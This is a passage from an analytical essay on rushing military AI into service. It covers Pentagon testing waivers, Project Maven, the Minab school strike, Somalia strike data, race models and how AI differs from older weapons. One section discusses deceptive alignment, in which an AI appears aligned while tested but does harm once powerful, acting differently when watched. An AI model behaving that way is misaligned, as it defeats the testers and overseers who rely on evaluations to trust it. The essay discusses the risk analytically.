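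The board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. But a commercial chatbot is unlikely to count as a major weapon, so most of the checks on it are probably department rules, which the board can waive. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many tests, if any, it has waived.

Hegseth reasoned that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the armed forces cannot work with models that are months or years old. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. He also told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and it went to war seven weeks later.

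He still wanted evidence from use. Small teams would put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and push out updates quickly. If somebody records the failures and fixes them, this is a kind of operational testing, and reliability should improve. Air University quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks", which makes a slow test as much of a danger as a faulty system.

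Replacing models so often could undo some of the reliability growth. The illustrative device described earlier fails about 16 times in its first 100 hours of use and 63 times in its first 1,000. If users received a new model every 100 hours, and each started with as many faults as the last, they would meet about 160 failures in 1,000 hours instead of 63. Replacement would reduce failures only if each new model started with less than 40% as many faults as the original. Hegseth wrote that the models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so new ones may well start with fewer faults, but the armed forces would need test results to know how many fewer. A newer model may also be worth having because it can do more, even if it fails more often.

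### Orders to test, and who would carry them out

In June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026). In it he accused earlier administrations of slowing AI down with "undue bureaucracy" and rivals of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. He argued that AI could protect American troops and make operations precise enough to minimise harm to civilians. He ordered agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay".

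The same memorandum requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The second deadline fell on 3 October, almost nine months after Hegseth set the 30-day target. A planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress.

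The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and published a Responsible AI plan with 64 lines of work in 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the plan's progress at a time when the department reported 378 uses of AI. The office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

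The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). Officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The gap began before Hegseth took office, so neither he nor his strategy could have started it. GAO recommended giving the council clear roles and meeting dates, and dealing with the staff shortage. The department accepted both recommendations.

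GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would monitor the system's output continuously, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO chose the ten, so these proportions may not hold for the other 368.

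In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office down a level, from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* cites a critic who thought the move signalled to the military that AI was not a priority, and supporters who expected it to get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. If the supporters are right, the office that both promotes AI and oversees its safety now has even more reason to favour speed.

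### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as the Pentagon's flagship AI project. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, describes the project's two main parts. One is a set of computer vision programs, trained on drone footage and other images, that pick out objects such as vehicles and people. The other is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines information from drones, radar, satellites and text on one display. Google was initially the Pentagon's partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests about its role in AI targeting.

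Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is a later addition. The New York Times (2026) reported that it works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for military intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Pentagon officials stress that commanders decide on strikes and that Maven cannot select or remove targets on its own.

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, new technology allowed more targeting, at much higher speed, than in earlier conflicts.

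If one officer had approved the first day's targets one after another, the officer would have had about 86 seconds for each. In practice, many officers share the task, and planners choose many targets long before a war. Still, each strike gets less attention as the number of strikes grows, unless the number of people checking also rises. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026: *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

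### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, roughly an hour after the bombing began, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show the school as part of the base, and images from 2016 show a fence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Many pupils came from families with ties to the Guard, but the children were civilians.

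Counts of the dead differ. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students died, according to The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*. Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), an NPR story, gives about 165 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives at least 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. In September, Bloomberg's account of a Pentagon inquiry gave a toll of more than 150, including 123 children. Some of these figures count only pupils, and two come from the Iranian government, which was at war with the country it blamed. Differences in who was counted can't explain the gap between 168 children and 123, and resolving it would require a list of names.

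Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called this a failure to take all feasible precautions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By late September the United States had still not officially accepted responsibility.

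The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike. Analysts normally review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence straight after such a strike, but nobody ordered that review, and it had not begun by early July, according to Egypt Independent. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also reports the delay, citing CNN.

In September Bloomberg reported the inquiry's findings. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the strike resulted from old intelligence, satellite images that were updated late and too much trust in AI. Bloomberg also reported that staff cuts had contributed. American databases still listed the site as a Guard facility, although it had been operating as a school.

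### How much of it was the AI

Officials had told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to ordinary human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. According to Semafor, the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the base at Minab was fixed and long known. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery was common in operations. He said a targeter was supposed to treat it as a starting point and check further, and that the failure to do so broke basic standards.

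Bloomberg's report does not necessarily contradict them. An analyst may have taken the school from an old list written without AI, then skipped a check because a modern system displayed the site without a warning. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The AI would then have made a human mistake more likely.

To decide whether Maven was to blame, one would need to know what the analysts saw on the screen, whether they believed Maven had verified it, and how often analysts without Maven make the same mistake. The inquiry may answer the first two questions. Its findings should count for more than the officials' statements in March, which came before investigators had finished, but the public has them only through a leak. Both sides also had reasons to prefer their own version, since blaming a person protects the programme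 and blaming the software can protect a commander.

Haste does not explain the outdated data. The fence had been visible from space for about ten years, so the wrong entry went uncorrected through a long period when nobody was rushing to field AI. None of the reports links the strike to the 30-day target or the cuts at the test office, and nobody has linked the year's friendly fire losses to automation.

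Hurry may explain why nobody caught the error. The school had its own website and could be found by scanning Iranian business listings. If an analyst needed two hours to check a target against such sources and recent images, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or one week's work for 50 people. The United States and Israel started the war, so planners could have done this beforehand without delaying anything. Two hours is a guess, but even ten hours per target would be little work for an organisation the size of the Pentagon.

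### More AI, this time for checking

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Targeters also use more public information, and commanders have tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

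Adding AI software as a second check can help even when the problem is too much trust in AI, because the software can catch errors that analysts miss. If analysts and software each miss 10% of wrong entries, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. Even if the analysts relax because the software is there and miss half, together they miss 5%, which is still better than the 10% that analysts miss alone.

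The benefit disappears if both rely on the same old database, because they will miss the same entries. The public information is therefore probably the most valuable of the changes, since it comes from outside the military's own files. Maven also cannot correct those files itself, so someone has to act on each warning and fix the entry, or the mistake will still be there for the next planner.

### Somalia before and after Maven

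Maven went into use in Somalia in December 2017, years before the war with Iran. Airwars had been tracking alleged American strikes there since 2007, so its researcher Namir Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven with the two years after. The results appeared in November 2026. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

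| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 came from more deaths per strike.

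AI may have had nothing to do with either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Looser rules would likely lead to both more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia at the time as "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14% to a little over 20%, but there were so few strikes that chance could easily have produced the increase.

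The study also does not rule out a role for AI. Maven may have made more strikes possible by finding more targets. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say it does, and he accepts that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes its effect almost impossible to measure.

A better study would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, in the same country and months and under the same rules. The US military may be unable to make this comparison even in secret. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing"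 whether it had used AI in particular strikes. If so, nobody can verify Trump's claim that AI makes operations more precise. Recording which strikes used AI would take little effort and would not slow any of them down.

### What the speed achieved

The best evidence in favour of Maven is the number of targets that American forces hit in Iran, though that number measures effort and does not show how many of the targets mattered or how many strikes went wrong. Speed should be most useful against moving targets. A mobile missile launcher may leave within minutes of firing, and destroying it quickly could save the people its next missile would hit. Semafor gives Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader whom American forces captured in January 2026, as an example of the kind of target AI helps to find.

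Maven can also detect things that people miss. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that nobody had noticed, and the ground commander called in an attack. As Shabibi recounts, the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

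If his account is right, the software was reliable and the strike was still a mistake. Maven did its job by finding a real vehicle, but it could not identify the people inside. A test that counted only correctly detected vehicles would have scored the detection as a success.

Greater precision would not necessarily reduce total harm. If AI cut civilian deaths per strike by a quarter but allowed three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would more than double. That could still be justified if the extra strikes ended the war sooner or prevented attacks that would have killed more people. Judging that would require knowing what the extra strikes achieved as well as how accurate they were.

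## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The public record does not show whether haste contributed to the strike on the school at Minab, so the case against hurrying military AI into use rests mainly on older accidents. To get from torpedoes and cargo ships to AI, one has to accept four claims:

1. Rivalry makes people cut testing.
2. Cutting tests causes failures.
3. The failures cost more than a delay would have.
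4. AI is like the older equipment in the ways that matter.

All four claims have to hold, just as every essential part of a V-2 had to work. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 41% sure of the whole argument.

### A model of a race

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. Both learn more about it over time, at a pace that depends partly on luck. In each period, a state can wait or go ahead with a version of its choice. A more capable version improves the state's chances in the race but raises the risk of a disaster, which would also hurt its rival.

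In a simplified case, a state that is behind can build a careful version or a hasty one. The hasty version is the better choice if the extra chance of winning, multiplied by how much worse it is to lose than to win, exceeds the extra chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm a disaster would do.

| The state that is behind | Chance of winning (careful, hasty) | Chance of disaster (careful, hasty) | It prefers haste if a disaster is less than |
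|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | 10%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 3 times as bad as losing |
| Far behind | 1%, 4% | 1%, 11% | 0.3 times as bad as losing |
| Close behind, after engineers make the hasty version safer | 10%, 40% | 1%, 6% | 6 times as bad as losing |

A state that is far behind gains little from haste, so it takes care unless it thinks losing is much worse than a disaster. A state that is close behind has more to gain. Hostility makes losing look worse, which makes haste more attractive in every case.

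Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. Greater enmity either raises the danger or has no effect. If a capable and very hostile state catches up with the leader, the danger falls because that state no longer has to gamble.

The last row shows an effect called risk compensation. Suppose a state thinks a disaster would be four times as bad as losing. Before the engineers' improvement, it takes care, and the risk of disaster is 1%. Afterwards it prefers the hasty version, and the risk rises to 6%. More safety work would eventually bring the risk below 1%, but a partial improvement increases it. The same could happen with military AI if commanders drop their other checks because the model has improved.

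The Soviet Union in 1960, which had few missiles that could reach the United States, resembles the capable state close behind its rival. Germany in December 1944 was so far behind that the model predicts it would have been careful, unless its leaders thought losing was worse than any accident, as they probably did.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out much of the pressure in the older cases. Nedelin wanted a launch by an anniversary, the V-2's developers lobbied Hitler, and the US Navy was competing with the US Air Force. A weapon could also be unreliable without rivalry, as the Mark 14 torpedo was after the Bureau of Ordnance neglected to test it properly during 15 years of peace.

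The Pentagon now faces both kinds of pressure. Its AI strategy describes a race in which "speed wins". Sullivan points out that the strategy also orders a review of funding for exercises that fail to make meaningful use of AI. A unit that is slow to adopt AI may therefore lose funding regardless of what China does.

### An experiment with rival players

An experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gives some evidence on whether real people behave like the states in the model. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each player ran a company in a technology race against one other player.

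In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step. Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

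The main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance, failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than players facing 60%. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

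The higher maximum may have made no difference because the rules let a player win with only a little haste. In a game of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, a player in the 90% group could choose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe. That player would win with a setback risk of only 10% and could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 each if both players always chose Safe. But the opponent could reason in the same way.

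The paper's title comes from patterns the researchers looked for after their predictions had failed, in 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

- **The rival's last move.** After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. For somebody otherwise equally likely to choose either, that raises the chance from 50% to about 65%.
- **Falling behind.** Each step behind raised the odds by about a third, or from 50% to about 57% for the same player. This estimate applies only when both players had just chosen Safe.

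The evidence about falling behind is weak. Race position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the four versions of the main analysis that included it (p = 0.048). In that version, the estimate was reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. The effect of the rival's move was significant in all four versions, but it fell by more than half, and just short of significance, in a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being less careful than others throughout.

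Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show whether rivalry makes people take more risks. Testing that would require a comparison group of players who developed the same technology alone. The setbacks also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a faulty weapon often harms other people.

Industrial history gives better evidence that rivalry can erode safety. Narayanan and Kapoor list American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation. They argue that in each case companies competed by neglecting safety because other people paid for the accidents, and that the race ended when regulation made the companies pay.

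### Whether skipped tests cause failures

Skipping a test causes harm only if the test would have revealed the fault. Testing the He 162's glue in damp air probably would have done so, but the standard tests of ship steel could not reveal the steel's fault.

Simple tests would have found some of the faults in civilian AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which began to behave strangely in long conversations. Its developers evidently did not expect anybody to exchange more than a handful of messages with it. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed for a similar reason, because its designers did not expect crews to leave the computer running for 100 hours. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. These examples show that developers miss obvious tests, but not that they do so because they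 are in a hurry.

Other faults take long experience to find. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades, because engineers could let them learn on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. Armies would also need time to learn how a targeting system behaves among real people and buildings, but the Pentagon allows only 30 days for adopting a new model.

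### Whether the failures cost more than a delay

Many people think the American military is too slow to adopt new technology. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, saying that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China because of regulation and bureaucracy. It also quotes Hegseth calling the acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* urges the department to stop treating AI applications "like science experiments".

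They may be right, but lost deterrence is much harder to measure than lost ships. In 1942 the Allies knew how many ships submarines were sinking each month, so planners could estimate the effect of delaying the Liberty programme. The available figures for AI mostly measure activity. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the American campaign in Iran opened at more than twice the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A higher tempo may shorten a campaign or only increase the destruction.

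The harm done by a delay also depends on who is fighting. Ukraine has a programme called Test in Ukraine that lets foreign companies try out new weapons in its war. Sullivan quotes its organisers as promising feedback "almost instantly", with no need to wait months for permits. He objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences of any failure while the manufacturers learn from it. That is true, but Ukrainians also suffer if useful weapons arrive late, much as Britain would have suffered from late cargo ships. A country at peace that copied Ukraine's methods would take the same risks for much less benefit.

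A planner can also undercount the harm. In the earlier example of a new aircraft, six months of tests were worthwhile only if the defect they might find would kill more than 150 people. A planner who counted each foreign civilian's death as a tenth of a death would wait only if the defect would kill more than 1,500 foreign civilians.

Most victims of the older accidents belonged to the side that had rushed its weapons into use, whereas a bad targeting system mostly harms other people. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine on 6 July 2026. Software guided the drones without operator control. Their makers had trained them to find fuel canisters, which Russia had identified near a petrol station. One drone strayed from its path and exploded beside three people running for shelter, killing them all. Russia had expected to lose the drone anyway,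 so the error gave it almost no reason to test more.

Speed can increase the harm even when accuracy improves. Sullivan writes that AI tools let the Israeli army go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase, although part of it must have come from the war itself. Even if the tools had cut the share of wrong targets by 99%, the army would still have identified about seven times as many wrong targets as before. Sullivan adds that the law of war weighs civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time. Each strike could therefore be lawful while total civilian deaths rose enormously.

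### How AI differs from the older equipment

**Engineers can repair software everywhere within hours.** Quick repair limits the harm a fault does, which is a good reason to accept more risk with AI than with ships. Air Force programmers fixed their overloaded flight-planning software within 12 hours during the evacuation of Kabul. But repairs were often quick in the older cases too, once somebody accepted that there was a fault. A submarine sailed with repaired firing pins a month after the test against the cliff at Kahoolawe, but that test came more than 20 months into the war. Quick delivery also does not make a repair correct, as the incomplete change to Patriot's clock software showed.

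**Every copy of a piece of software has the same faults.** Earlier weapons also shared faults, as when all Mark 14 torpedoes ran too deep, but identical software can fail everywhere at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 units use software that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, about ten units lose the software on an average day, and their neighbours can help them. If the failures have one cause, all 1,000 units lose it on the same day, and an enemy who knows the cause can choose the day.

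A fault report from one unit can warn the others that use the same model. Buying from several suppliers can also reduce the risk of a shared failure, but only if the units use different models and those models do not share faults. Sullivan notes that in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

**Simulated tests are cheap.** To be 95% confident that a device fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At $10,000 a torpedo, those trials would have cost the Bureau of Ordnance $300 million, but a computer can run 30,000 simulated cases overnight. The armed forces therefore have less excuse for skipping tests of AI than they had with torpedoes.

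A simulation includes only the conditions its designers thought of. Newport's tank of still water could not have shown that a moving torpedo ran too deep. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that exams are a limited test of AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge more than a lawyer's practical skills.

**AI has no complete specification.** An inspector could check a steel plate against a written standard, but nobody can write down the right answer to every question an officer might ask a language model, so a tester has no complete list to check the model against. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) proposes ways to measure the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The paper describes its definition of reliability as a working one, which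 shows how new such measurement is.

Hurried use of AI is riskier than hurried use of a device with a settled design, for two reasons. The first is the spread of AI agents. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt them over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to cyberattacks. The second is that each new model needs new tests, since results for the old one may not apply to it.

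**AI may behave differently in a test.** A firing pin, by contrast, jammed whether or not anybody was watching. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worry called deceptive alignment, in which a system seems to follow its makers' intentions while they evaluate it but does harm once it has gained enough power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and argues that testers can catch it by examining a model's inner workings and using other AI systems. The paper was not written about weapons, but a system that can deceive its testers may behave differently in battle than it did in a trial. The argument may prove right, but an army that adopts each model within 30 days will have little time for such examinations. Tests have also misled people about human operators, as the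 Navy's predictable Aegis trials did.

**Civilian companies develop AI for civilian customers.** Kaiser, Colt and Raytheon were also private companies, but they built ships, rifles and missiles for the government. By the time a commercial chatbot reaches the Pentagon, millions of people will have used it and found many of its faults. But they will not have used it to find a missile launcher in a blurred satellite image, so the Pentagon can learn little from their experience about how it handles that kind of task.

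Suppliers may become less willing to raise doubts about safety if they see a customer punish objections. Colt warned the Army about the M16's powder, and the Army let the company avoid the test. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk because of limits the company had placed on military use of its AI. According to Sullivan, American forces reportedly used that AI against Iran less than 24 hours later.

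**An AI targeting error may leave no physical evidence.** German engineers found out why V-2s broke up by camping where they fell, and the Tinosa's captain brought a torpedo home for inspection after others failed to explode. When an AI system helps to pick the wrong house, the weapon itself works, so the wreckage holds no evidence of the software's error, and the record may still list the dead as enemies.

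Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents in which American operations harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012. People were making this mistake long before AI, so a good AI system could reduce it. But he adds that officials have strong incentives to record a doubtful strike as a success. Mistakes in civilian uses of AI tend to come out. For example, a judge notices when a chatbot has invented a legal case. Military software could keep a complete log of what it showed to whom. That log would be better evidence than most wreckage, but only if somebody saves it and lets investigators read it.

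AI is safer to rush into service than a ship or a torpedo, provided that people notice its faults, because it can be repaired quickly and tested cheaply in simulation. Secrecy, missing evidence and possible deception during tests make those faults harder to notice. The Mark 14 torpedo is therefore a closer parallel to military AI than the Liberty ship, whose cracks were visible from the deck.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

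Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow adoption partly on about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They say safety is a major reason, because testers cannot foresee every condition in which a complex model will operate.

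They also think that companies that pay for their accidents will take care. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and decided to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving business. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and Tesla, which Narayanan and Kapoor also describe as aggressive, was still in the market. They admit that social media turned out differently, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Targeting errors are likely to be similarly hard to trace.

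They argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that built the reactor. They therefore see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race each other into unsafe uses of civilian AI. They leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and "unique dynamics".

The same reasoning predicts a race in military AI, because an army can pass much of the harm on to its enemy's civilians. Sullivan reaches this conclusion, and the events of 2026 support it. He criticises the extension of the theory to war more than the theory itself, which was never presented as applying to war.

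Other critics reject the theory for civilian AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to two of them:

- The writer Scott Alexander argues that AI could speed up its own improvement. They reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the main obstacles lie outside the technology, in the organisations and laws that govern its use. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.
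- The journalist Derek Thompson argues that even its developers cannot foresee what AI will be able to do, which could justify restricting what they may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they prefer to make hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to damage.

In their reply to Thompson, they accept that attackers can do harm with AI without the slow work of adapting an organisation to it. An army, as a large organisation, does have to adapt, but it can do a great deal of damage before it has finished. Neither essay discusses how armed forces test or adopt AI. *At a glance*, which lists their most important essays up to August 2026, includes none about the military.

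One of their warnings, that having access to a technology is different from using it, does help to judge claims about military AI. Almost a year after OpenAI added slower, more careful "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Sullivan writes that the Pentagon has given advanced AI to millions of its personnel, but that shows little about how much they rely on it. The use of Maven in the war with Iran is much stronger evidence that the armed forces have adopted AI quickly for at least one dangerous task.

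### Do the older cases support them?

The older cases support Narayanan and Kapoor in one way, because people eventually found and fixed most of the faults without having to ban welding or jet engines. Yards rounded the hatch corners, and technicians lightened the firing pins. The Navy's jets became safer over decades as pilots, instructors and maintenance crews adapted to them.

But the cases contradict their claim that a system has to prove itself in less important work before anybody trusts it with serious decisions, which they call "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". The Navy sent the Mark 14 to war after two live shots with its magnetic exploder, and the Army relied on Patriot against Scuds although it had never faced one in combat. Civilian organisations may follow the rule more often, since regulators and courts can punish them for breaking it.

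Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of why companies become careful also explains when the armed forces repaired their equipment. Most repairs came after influential people had suffered from the faults or heard from those who had. Submarine captains complained to their admirals, and soldiers wrote to parents who wrote to Congress. Even so, repairs often took more than a year, and many people died in the meantime.

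The prisoners who built the V-2 had nobody to complain to, and conditions in the factory improved only when the SS wanted to keep trained workers alive. Families in Somalia or southern Iran can complain, but they cannot vote out an American official, and American courts rarely hear their cases. Outsiders can sometimes get a system fixed, as happened with Maven after the Minab strike, but that strike had killed more than 100 children and news organisations around the world had reported it.
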